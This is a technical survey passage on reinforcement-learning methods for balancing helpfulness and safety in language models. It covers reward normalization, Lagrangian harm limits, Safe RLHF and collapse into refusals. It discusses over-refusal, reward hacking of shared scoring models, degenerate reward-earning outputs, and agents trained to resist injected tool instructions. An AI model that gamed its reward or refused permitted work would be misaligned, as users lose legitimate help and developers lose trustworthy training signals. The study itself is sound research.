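Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the other model. They found its answer more helpful 53 percent of the time, less helpful 30 percent of the time, and equally helpful otherwise. It also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

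The paper also compares o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on safe completions. GPT-5 did better, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the reward. Even the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, and no version was trained on the sum of the scores. But both scoring models judged only the final response, so step-level rewards are not necessary for making a model more helpful without making it less safe.

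### Later repairs that change the size of the signal

Other methods change different parts of the calculation. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) rescales the advantages for each prompt. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compute a separate gradient for each objective and then combine them. The table compares these methods with the weighting methods of Lu and Zheng and their colleagues.

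| Method | What it changes | Tested on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weighting | Overall reward size, or the weights | Mathematics | Fixed weights |
| CorrGRPO | Update size for each prompt | Programming, tool calling, agent security | GRPO, and GDPO for programming only |
| DARA | Weight of rarely active rewards | Tool calling, mathematics | GRPO, GDPO and two newer methods |
| ORPG | Combination of gradients | Helpfulness and safety, mathematics | GRPO, GDPO and one newer method |
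| RACO | Combination of gradients from fixed preference pairs | Summarizing, safety | Other multi-objective alignment methods |

**Dynamic weighting.** One of the two methods from Lu and colleagues checks after each training step whether the model has reached a new best combination of accuracy, brevity and clarity. If so, it multiplies all rewards in the next step by a larger factor, up to 2. Otherwise it multiplies them by 0.5. The factor is the same for every objective, so their relative weights never change.

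GRPO's standard form divides by the standard deviation, which also cancels a common factor. Any difference from fixed weights under GRPO should therefore be due to chance, and accuracy differed by up to 1.8 points. The differences were no larger under two other algorithms, where the factor can matter, so the reported advantage over fixed weights may well be noise.

Their other method does change the weights, using gradients to estimate which objective's training contributes most to overall improvement. On Qwen3-8B, it beat three fixed settings on accuracy, length and clarity together. But Lu and Jiang later found that this model's accuracy did not fall under joint training, so Qwen3-8B is a relatively easy case.

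**CorrGRPO.** GRPO's denominator is the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on how much each reward varies and how the rewards correlate. CorrGRPO keeps only the correlations ρ:

$$A^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_k\big(r_k^{(j)}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l}\rho_{kl}}}$$

CorrGRPO is designed to stop rewards that vary widely from dominating the denominator. As in GRPO, the denominator still grows when rewards rise and fall together, which shrinks the advantages. In the example with two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5. Totals of 0 and 2 also give ±0.5, because the two rewards are perfectly correlated and the denominator doubles. CorrGRPO therefore treats the second reward as a duplicate, which conflicts with GDPO's reasoning that it is additional evidence. Two responses are too few to determine which treatment is right.

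Hu and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1 percent of a set of programming problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8 percent under GRPO and 16.2 percent under GDPO. They also trained agents to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool output. On a security benchmark not used in training, one 7-billion-parameter model's combined score for usefulness and security was 42.0 percent before training, 31.4 percent after GRPO and 47.9 percent after CorrGRPO.

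But Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO changes only the length of a prompt's reward gradient, not its direction. In the programming experiments, no reward had a weight above 0.60, so unless some rewards were negatively correlated, the advantages were at most about a third the size of GRPO's. The KL penalty kept its usual weight, so it had more influence relative to the rewards. A fair test would also tune GRPO's learning rate and KL penalty. When Hu and colleagues added their denominator to GDPO, the average score on four programming benchmarks fell slightly, from 48.9 to 48.2 percent.

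**DARA.** Zheng and colleagues start from GDPO and correct for how often each reward gives any signal. A pass-or-fail reward is active only in groups that contain both a pass and a failure. If a response passes with probability *p*, the chance of such a group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

A group is active for a reward when its responses don't all receive the same value. If each response independently earns a binary reward with probability *p*, a group of four has an 88 percent chance of being active when *p* is 0.5 but only 8 percent when *p* is 0.02. Under GDPO, each active group contributes the same sum of squared advantages, so a rarely active reward contributes less over the batch. DARA divides the highest share of active groups for any reward by each reward's own share, then multiplies that reward's advantages by the square root of the result. In this example, the factor for the rarer reward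 is about 3.4.

The same 8 percent applies when *p* is 0.98, so the formula treats a reward that is too hard the same as one the model has almost mastered. In the mathematics experiments, it increased the weight of the length reward when the model was already earning it almost every time. DeepSeek-R1-7B reached 99 percent compliance after 50 steps, compared with 142 for GDPO, but its accuracy at step 50 was 56.0 percent, compared with 57.5 for GDPO and 58.3 for GRPO. A variant that enlarges only positive advantages kept accuracy at 58.3 percent and reached the same compliance after 56 steps.

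These comparisons are among the fairer ones because Zheng and colleagues ran every method in the same training system and repeated each tool-calling experiment for a total of five runs, but the mathematics runs shared a single random seed. Neither task involves safety, and the clearest benefit is that models learn format and length faster.

### Combining gradients or policies

The methods so far produce one advantage for each response. ORPG instead keeps a separate clipped objective for each reward and computes each objective's gradient over all the model's parameters. If two gradients point in broadly the same direction, ORPG reduces the influence of the longer one. For example, if their lengths are 4 and 1, the longer gradient has four times the influence of the shorter one in a plain sum, and ORPG moves this ratio toward 2 to 1.

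If the gradients conflict, ORPG removes the conflicting part. For example, if the gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the second partly undoes the first, and removing the conflicting part from the second leaves (0, 1). When the first objective has priority, the update is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), which preserves all of the first objective's gradient. When the objectives have equal priority, ORPG adjusts both gradients.

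Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct three times with each method and scored its helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The plain sum accounts for more than half of ORPG's gain over GDPO in harmlessness, but almost none of its gain in helpfulness. The runs with separate gradients also calculated advantages differently from GDPO, so part of the improvement may not come from combining gradients. The same two scoring models appear to produce the training rewards and the final scores, so reward hacking could raise both.

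The experiment also contained little conflict. The two gradients never opposed each other in the plain-sum runs, and they did so only late in training in ORPG's runs. Most of the gain came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. The training prompts were general instructions, many of which create no conflict between helpfulness and safety. Dangerous or ambiguous requests would be a harder test.

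In mathematics, ORPG reached 66.7 percent accuracy with responses 19 percent shorter than the original model's. The other trained models scored between 59.4 and 60.7 percent, with much shorter responses. The comparison is uneven because ORPG counted length only among correct answers, while the other methods rewarded short answers even when they were wrong. Liu and colleagues had already shown that this kind of conditioning on correctness can raise accuracy by itself.

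RACO applies a similar idea to fixed pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction toward the objective that would otherwise improve least. To keep the correction from overriding the developer's preferences, RACO caps each objective's share of it at the weight the developer chose. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the uncapped shares are 0.1 and 0.9, RACO reduces the 0.9 to 0.2. The second objective then counts twice as much as the first in the correction, instead of nine times as much.

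Chen and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, any point where this procedure settles is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, where its gradient is zero. RACO can therefore take a better route and may end at a different critical point, but its goal is still the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs in summarizing and safety on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models learned from fixed data, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method would stabilize reinforcement learning.

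*Policy decomposition* separates the objectives more completely by training a different policy for each and merging them afterwards. Zheng and colleagues describe a recent method, SMOPD, that trains a specialist for each reward and then has one model learn from them. Liu and colleagues mention another that merges the specialists when the model is in use. The specialists can't interfere with each other during their own training. But the conflict returns at the merging step, because the merged model still has to respond to requests that one specialist would answer and another would refuse.

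## Setting a limit on harm instead of a price

When a reward weighs harm against helpfulness, a model may cause more harm whenever the gain in helpfulness is large enough. A developer may prefer to set a limit on harm and maximize helpfulness within it. This formulation is called *constrained reinforcement learning*.

### The constrained problem

The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the policy sees the situation so far, takes an action, earns a reward and incurs a cost. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to text by treating each token as an action and all the text before it as the situation. The problem is then

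$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where *J<sub>R</sub>* is the expected total reward, *J<sub>C</sub>* is the expected total cost and *d* is the limit.

A limit can express a preference that no weights can. No weighted sum selects C from the previous section's three policies, A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0.45, 0.45). But if the second score must be at least 0.45, A is ruled out and C beats B on the first score.

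The usual way of solving the problem brings the weights back, however. It uses the *Lagrangian*, which charges the policy for exceeding the limit:

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The multiplier λ is still a price, but training now sets it. Two updates alternate. The first improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and the second adjusts the multiplier with a step size α:

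$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The weight on harm rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. At any moment, the policy is trained on an ordinary weighted sum, so with the three policies above, training would switch between A and B and never reach C.

### Why the updates oscillate

Suppose a model can either comply with a doubtful request, which earns a reward of 1 and causes harm of 0.5, or refuse, which earns no reward and causes no harm. The limit on expected harm is 0.2. If the model complies with probability *p*, its expected harm is 0.5*p*, so it earns the most expected reward within the limit by complying with probability 0.4.

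The Lagrangian is *p*(1 − 0.5λ) + 0.2λ. When λ is below 2, always complying maximizes it. When λ is above 2, always refusing does. Only at exactly 2 is a probability of 0.4 among the best choices, and there every other probability is equally good. If the policy moves to its best response each time and α is 1, training goes round in a circle:

| Multiplier | Best response | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
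|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | Always comply | +0.3 | 2.15 |
| 2.15 | Always refuse | −0.2 | 1.95 |
| 1.95 | Always comply | +0.3 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | Always refuse | −0.2 | 2.05 |
| 2.05 | Always refuse | −0.2 | 1.85 |

A smaller α keeps the multiplier closer to 2, but the policy still jumps between the extremes.

Real policies change gradually, which smooths the cycle but doesn't end it. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so the penalty is strongest just as the cost gets back down to the limit, and the policy continues past 0.4 toward refusing everything. The same overshoot happens in reverse when the policy moves back.

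*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses a simple problem with this structure. If the policy and multiplier updates both use the values from the previous step, the cycle grows. Using the new policy to update the multiplier stops the growth in that problem, but the cycling continues.

### Averaging, damping and KL penalties

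The policy in the table complies in two rounds out of five, which is exactly the frequency that puts its average cost at the limit. Each change in the multiplier is α times the excess cost, so if the multiplier ends where it began, the excess must average zero. The standard guarantees for these methods cover this average over training, not the final model that developers deploy.

Keeping all the checkpoints and picking one at random for each request would give the right average, but it requires storing many models. Averaging their parameters takes less storage but gives a different result. Suppose three checkpoints have log-odds of −4 for complying and two have +4. Their probabilities average 0.40, while their average log-odds of −0.8 give a probability of 0.31.

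*Damping* makes the multiplier depend on the trend in excess cost as well as its current level. Li and colleagues replace the current excess cost *g<sub>t</sub>* with 2*g<sub>t</sub>* − *g<sub>t−1</sub>*. If the excess was 0.10 at the last step and is 0.06 now, the multiplier rises as if the excess were 0.02, so its growth slows before the cost reaches the limit. They prove that an idealized version of their method, which also corrects the policy update, converges to the solution, but for policies with shared parameters they prove only that it gets close to the solution.

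They also trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with and without damping. The damped run met the safety limit, and the undamped run ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make undamped training unstable. The experiment shows that damping tolerates bad settings, and a well-tuned undamped run might have done as well.

A KL penalty makes the change in behavior around λ = 2 gradual instead of sudden. If the reference model complies half the time and the penalty has weight β, the best response has log-odds of complying of (1 − 0.5λ)/β. With β = 0.1, the model complies 62 percent of the time at λ = 1.9 and 38 percent at λ = 2.1, and it reaches the solution of 40 percent at about λ = 2.08. With β = 0.001, the weight Kim and Kumar used, the change is almost sudden again, and the probability drops from 99 percent to 1 percent between λ = 1.99 and λ = 2.01.

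Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that, with a KL penalty, the expected cost of the best policy never rises as the multiplier increases. A binary search can therefore find the right multiplier without oscillation. They use this approach to choose among responses from a model whose weights stay fixed.

When the policy and multiplier train together, the KL penalty also damps the cycle by pulling the policy toward the reference model. Whether this is enough depends on the step size. In a two-action example from Li and colleagues with β = 0.05, ordinary updates failed to settle at a step size of 0.6. If both updates use the previous step's values, a linear approximation near the solution gives a threshold of about 0.24, below which ordinary updates would have settled without any special method.

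### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023. Their annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that a cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe.

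Workers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62 percent).

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still made the model give harmful answers. Human reviewers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means the final model would beat the original about 89 percent of the time on helpfulness and 80 percent on harmlessness.

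These gains come from the whole pipeline, including new data in every round. The researchers tested the limit itself more closely by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, did better, but GPT-4 still rated their results below those of the adaptive multiplier on both goals.

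A finer search over fixed weights might have closed this gap. With a KL penalty, the solution to the constrained problem is in principle also the best policy for one fixed weight, which is the final value of the multiplier. The adaptive method's clearest advantage is that it searches for this weight during a single run.

Safe RLHF's results also depend on the base model. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) compared it with four other methods in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, using GPT-4o to rate helpfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF received the second-highest rating. On Mistral-7B, it scored 3.4 while the others scored between 4.7 and 5.0, although its harmlessness was among the best. Liang, Hsu and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as prone to making models overly cautious.

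### What an average limit permits

Dai and colleagues first applied their constraint to every response to every prompt. Because that is hard to guarantee, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost, which allows very safe responses to make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are unsafe.

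The two-action example has the same flaw. Each time the model complies, the harm is 0.5, which is over the limit of 0.2. The average is acceptable only because the model refuses 60 percent of the time, and those refusals don't protect the people who get the harmful answer.

Rectified policy optimization (RePO) counts every negative cost as zero, so safe responses no longer offset unsafe ones. The two costs above become 0 and 5, their average is 2.5, and the penalty grows. For responses that are already safe, the model trains on helpfulness alone. The penalty rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls, so it can't oscillate, but it also can't decrease if the model becomes too cautious.

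Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged safety on different sets of prompts, so their percentages aren't comparable with each other:

| Base model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
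| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF's average cost on Alpaca-7B was −12.5, far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model classified more than 9 percent of its responses as unsafe. The Llama comparison is fairer, because the Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's agreement matters more than the exact percentages.

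### Confidence tests and fixed penalties

A second weakness of limiting average harm is that a finite sample can make a model look safer than it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in two steps. During training, the method applies the limit to the average harm score plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which leaves a margin for error. It then tests the model on prompts held back from training, and returns no model unless a statistical upper bound on the average harm score is within the limit.

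They allowed a 10 percent chance of returning an unsafe model and observed no failures in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, all 30 trials would succeed only about 4 percent of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. They also compared the new method with Safe RLHF at five increasingly strict limits. The new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though with only one run at each limit.

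The guarantee still applies to average harm, so some responses can exceed the limit if others fall far enough below it. It also depends on the cost model's scores being accurate and on users sending the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with the changing multiplier. They subtract a fixed penalty λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and nothing when it doesn't. In the two-action example, the objective becomes

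$$p-\lambda\,\max(0.5p-0.2,\;0)$$

With λ = 3, this rises until *p* = 0.4 and then falls, so 0.4 is now the single best choice, as it is for any λ above 2. With updates of a fixed size, *p* will still hover around 0.4, because the slope changes abruptly from +1 to −0.5 there.

In practice, nobody knows in advance that the threshold is 2. Pandit and colleagues prove that a penalty of *R*<sub>max</sub>/ε keeps the excess cost below ε, where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward. For an excess of at most 0.01 in this example, that penalty is 100, fifty times the threshold. In their experiments, they chose a moderate penalty by trial, which gives up some of the certainty the method is named for.

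Human reviewers compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred it 677 times to 455 for harmlessness and 602 to 503 for helpfulness, with ties on the rest. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model, so the penalty may not explain these results. The old cost model could penalize refusals for mentioning the danger, which no rule for the multiplier can fix. For example, it scored as unsafe a reply that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it.

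### Limits with GRPO

Safe RLHF uses PPO and trains separate networks to predict reward and cost. With GRPO, a developer must choose whether to normalize the reward and the costs together or separately. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice affects whether the multiplier works as intended.

Normalizing only the combined score gives more influence to whichever signal varies more, so the multiplier alone no longer sets the balance between reward and cost. Within a single prompt's group, this difference in spread causes the distortion. Girgis and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the shared denominator, which changes with the multiplier, but that denominator divides all of a prompt's terms equally and so can only change how much the prompt counts relative to others.

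They tested both versions on grade-school mathematics problems. Brevity was the reward, and correctness, format and whole-number answers were the constraints. This makes correctness something the model has to maintain while it shortens its answers:

| Method | Correct, 1.5B model | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Length, 7B model (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 |
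| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized together | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalized separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 |

On the 7B model, the more accurate methods also produced responses at least twice as long, so they balanced the goals differently. The 1.5B model gives better evidence because constrained GRPO with separate normalization was 8.3 points more accurate than GDPO at almost the same length (293 and 297 tokens). Each response received one score per objective at its end, so the gain did not require step-level feedback.

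A multiplier doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the limit. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues required the model to stay within the drivable area in 99 percent of scenes. It did so in 92.8 percent of real scenes with separate normalization and 88.7 percent with joint normalization, up from 78.9 percent before reinforcement learning. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate normalization to models that control robots.

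### Limits on single steps

All these limits apply to whole responses or whole runs. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within a total cost limit and still violate a constraint at a particular step. Suppose an agent takes three steps with costs of 0, 0.5 and 0. It meets a total limit of 0.6 but breaks a limit of 0.2 per step. Three steps at 0.19 each would meet both limits, but thirty such steps would meet only the per-step limit, because their total cost would be 5.7.

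A limit per step suits an action that does damage by itself, such as deleting a database, while a total limit suits harm that accumulates, such as revealing a person's identity one detail at a time. Limits per step are harder to enforce because a single multiplier can't be right for every situation. A multiplier large enough to prevent the deletion would discourage harmless steps elsewhere.

### When the cost arrives only at the end

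A constrained Markov decision process allows a cost at every token, but for language models the cost usually comes from a judge that reads the finished response. Peng and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, assign this entire cost to the last token, which leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. If a long answer contains one dangerous sentence, a higher multiplier under GRPO increases the penalty on the harmless sentences as much as on the dangerous one.

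PPO can do better with a cost critic, a network that predicts the final cost from the text so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost advantage of an action as the expected cost after the action minus the expected cost before it. If the predicted cost is −4 before the dangerous sentence and +5 after it, the cost advantages of that sentence's tokens add up to 9, while tokens that leave the prediction unchanged have a cost advantage of zero. The critic thus turns a single score into feedback at many points, but only if it has learned which sentences raise the cost.

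That is hard to learn from final scores alone. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for rewards in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. Their critic's value predictions became more accurate as they gave it more sample responses to the same task, and better predictions made the policy improve faster. The approach might carry over to costs, but they did not test that.

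Most experiments with costs on individual steps come from outside language modelling. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for control tasks. The method multiplies the predicted cost of each action by λ and adjusts λ during use. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) is closer to language modelling and treats breaches of a service agent's dialogue policy as costs in multi-turn conversations. Its multiplier responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. Responding to the rate of change damps oscillation, much as Li and colleagues' correction does, so an improvement from this method could come from the steadier multiplier rather than from finer-grained costs.

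An experiment to separate the two would have to fix the limit, the multiplier rule and each response's total cost, and change only whether the cost arrives at the harmful step or at the end. The experiments on search agents, covered later, test step-level safety rewards more directly.

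## Collapse into refusals and other narrow behaviour

A badly tuned multiplier can push a policy toward refusing everything and then back again. Other policies get stuck in a narrow behaviour. Researchers call this "collapse", a word they use for at least three problems.

*Loss of variety* means a model gives fewer kinds of response to the same prompt. The usual measure is entropy, the average of −log π over the tokens the model might write next. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06.

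A *degenerate solution* is a response that earns a high reward without doing the task. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies an example in which a model is rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own responses. The model can then earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

A *score collapse* is a sudden fall in a measured score during training, whatever its cause. The model's outputs can become more varied (higher entropy) or less varied when this happens. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open model, on random rewards. With 10,000 varied prompts, its entropy jumped at about step 400, and its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly. Accuracy on grade-school problems dropped from 86 to about 32 percent, while the scores for general knowledge and instruction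 following fell by only two or three points.

Signal collapse, described earlier, is different again because it concerns the advantages and not the model's responses.

### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Training with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which shows how easily it can lead to a narrow policy. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses. Setting its derivative for each response *y* to zero gives

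$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\mu=0$$

where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this for the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response gets its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β, and *Z* rescales the results. For two responses *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels:

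$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Suppose a model refuses a request 1 percent of the time, and a refusal scores 0.1 more than its usual answer. The best policy then refuses 99.6 percent of the time. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 12, and the best policy refuses 11 percent of the time. The formula gives the end point of training, and a short run may stop well before it.

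GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that narrow behaviour is often optimal under the objective rather than a failure to optimize it. They also point out that responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. If one correct solution is 99 times as likely as another under the reference model, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 for any β.

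Their remedy raises the reward of good but rare responses. In this example, with β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.046 would make the two solutions equally likely. They report more varied outputs from language models and chemical models, with no loss of quality. The method changes the size of a response's reward, so it does not need step-level feedback.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly concludes from the same formula that the best policy can't collapse onto a single response, because every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be too small to offer much protection. In the refusal example, all other answers together keep about 0.4 percent at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.001 the model would never produce one in practice.

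A real network may also be unable to match the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, in this case, a small β favours policies concentrated on a few valid responses. These policies are easy to reach and their responses are almost always valid, which outweighs their distance from the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing its cause.

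### Entropy loss and lost solutions

This narrowing occurs in experiments even with a single objective. In *ReCo* (2026), the entropy of a small mathematics model ended at 0.041 under GRPO and 0.164 under a version that reweights responses to counter concentration. Both models had moved a similar KL distance from the reference model, so KL distance is a poor guide to how much variety a model has lost.

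*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training sets of equal size and finds that less varied problems usually lead to lower entropy.

Lower entropy is harmless if the model only stops making mistakes, so a better test for collapse is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30 percent of the time, which gives it a pass@16 of almost 100 percent. If after training it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, its single-attempt accuracy doubles to 60 percent, but its pass@16 falls to 60 percent.

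*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that accuracy on one attempt often rises while success over many attempts falls. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds the same pattern on the training problems. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved new problems quickly at first, but eventually solved fewer than the original model did with the same number of samples. Training also reduced the number of different answers the model gave to problems it had not yet solved, where variety is most useful.

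Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, link score collapse to the loss of distinct strategies. They group responses into strategies according to whether training on one response also makes the others more likely. These groups roughly match different ways of solving a problem. On a mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under five training methods, two of which penalized distance from the reference model. Tests with prompts showed that the models had lost access to distinct strategies.

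The paper's method uses prompts for several solution approaches to each problem and keeps any one from dominating. It prevented the collapse and raised accuracy by up to 13.4 points over other methods. However, another AI model suggested the approaches used in training, so some of the gain may come from that model's hints.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that entropy also increases when a model spreads probability over invalid outputs. High entropy is therefore good evidence of useful variety only when accuracy or pass@k does not fall.

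### Why refusing everything can pay

A safety objective is often easy to satisfy because a one-line refusal earns a high safety score on almost any prompt, whereas a helpful answer has to fit the question. If the training prompts are all dangerous and the reward measures only safety, refusing everything is an optimal policy.

Harmless prompts weaken the incentive to refuse everything if the reward penalizes refusing them. Suppose 40 percent of prompts are dangerous. A safe response to one of these, such as a refusal, earns 1, and so does any answer to a harmless prompt. Refusing everything then earns 0.4 on average, while refusing only the dangerous prompts earns 1. If 90 percent of prompts were dangerous, refusing everything would earn 0.9, and learning to tell the two kinds apart would add only 0.1.

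The KL formula gives each prompt its own best policy, so in theory the harmless prompts have no effect on the dangerous ones. In a real network, shared parameters let refusals spread from dangerous prompts to harmless ones such as the Python question, while training on harmless prompts pushes the network back towards answering.

This push has to come early, because once a model almost always refuses a harmless prompt, it rarely samples an answer that GRPO could reinforce.

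### A safety judge as the reward

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) tested several safety rewards. Jev is a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The basic reward was one minus this probability on harmful prompts, and one minus the probability that the response was a refusal on other prompts. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40 percent were harmful, 30 percent were borderline and 30 percent were general instructions.

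Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained with GRPO for 300 steps at β = 0.001. A separate model judged their responses to harmful prompts, and the safety score is the share of responses it did not judge clearly unsafe. The table gives Llama's lowest average safety score over any 25 steps after the first 25, and its final refusal rate on harmless prompts that look risky. Each cell shows two runs with different random seeds.

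| Reward | Lowest safety score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 28.7% |
| Jev's probability | 0.764, 0.866 | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 0.712, 0.716 | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Jev, with GPT-4o mini for uncertain cases | 0.530, 0.731 | 49.7%, 39.3% |
| GPT-4o mini's verdict as 0 or 1 | 0.782, 0.429 | 29.7%, 31.5% |
| Jev's probability plus helpfulness | 0.939, 0.865 | 42.8%, 22.9% |
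| WildGuard, an open safety model | 0.955, 0.926 | 59.1%, 19.6% |

The two models whose scores fell furthest, to 0.429 and 0.530, shifted toward harmful answers rather than refusals. The model that fell to 0.429 complied with 28.7 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench before training, 73.0 percent at step 100, and 1.7 percent at step 200. The other model also recovered on HarmBench, but its safety score on the training prompts ended lower than it started.

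Both falls happened with GPT-4o mini as a judge, but the second run with each reward fell much less, and two seeds per reward are too few to separate the judge's effect from chance. No Qwen run fell below 0.78. Scoring responses as 0 or 1 isn't enough to explain the falls either, because the score never fell below 0.71 with Jev's 0-or-1 verdicts. However, 92 percent of harmful-prompt groups had eight identical rewards under those verdicts, which left nothing to learn from, compared with 70 to 75 percent under Jev's probabilities.

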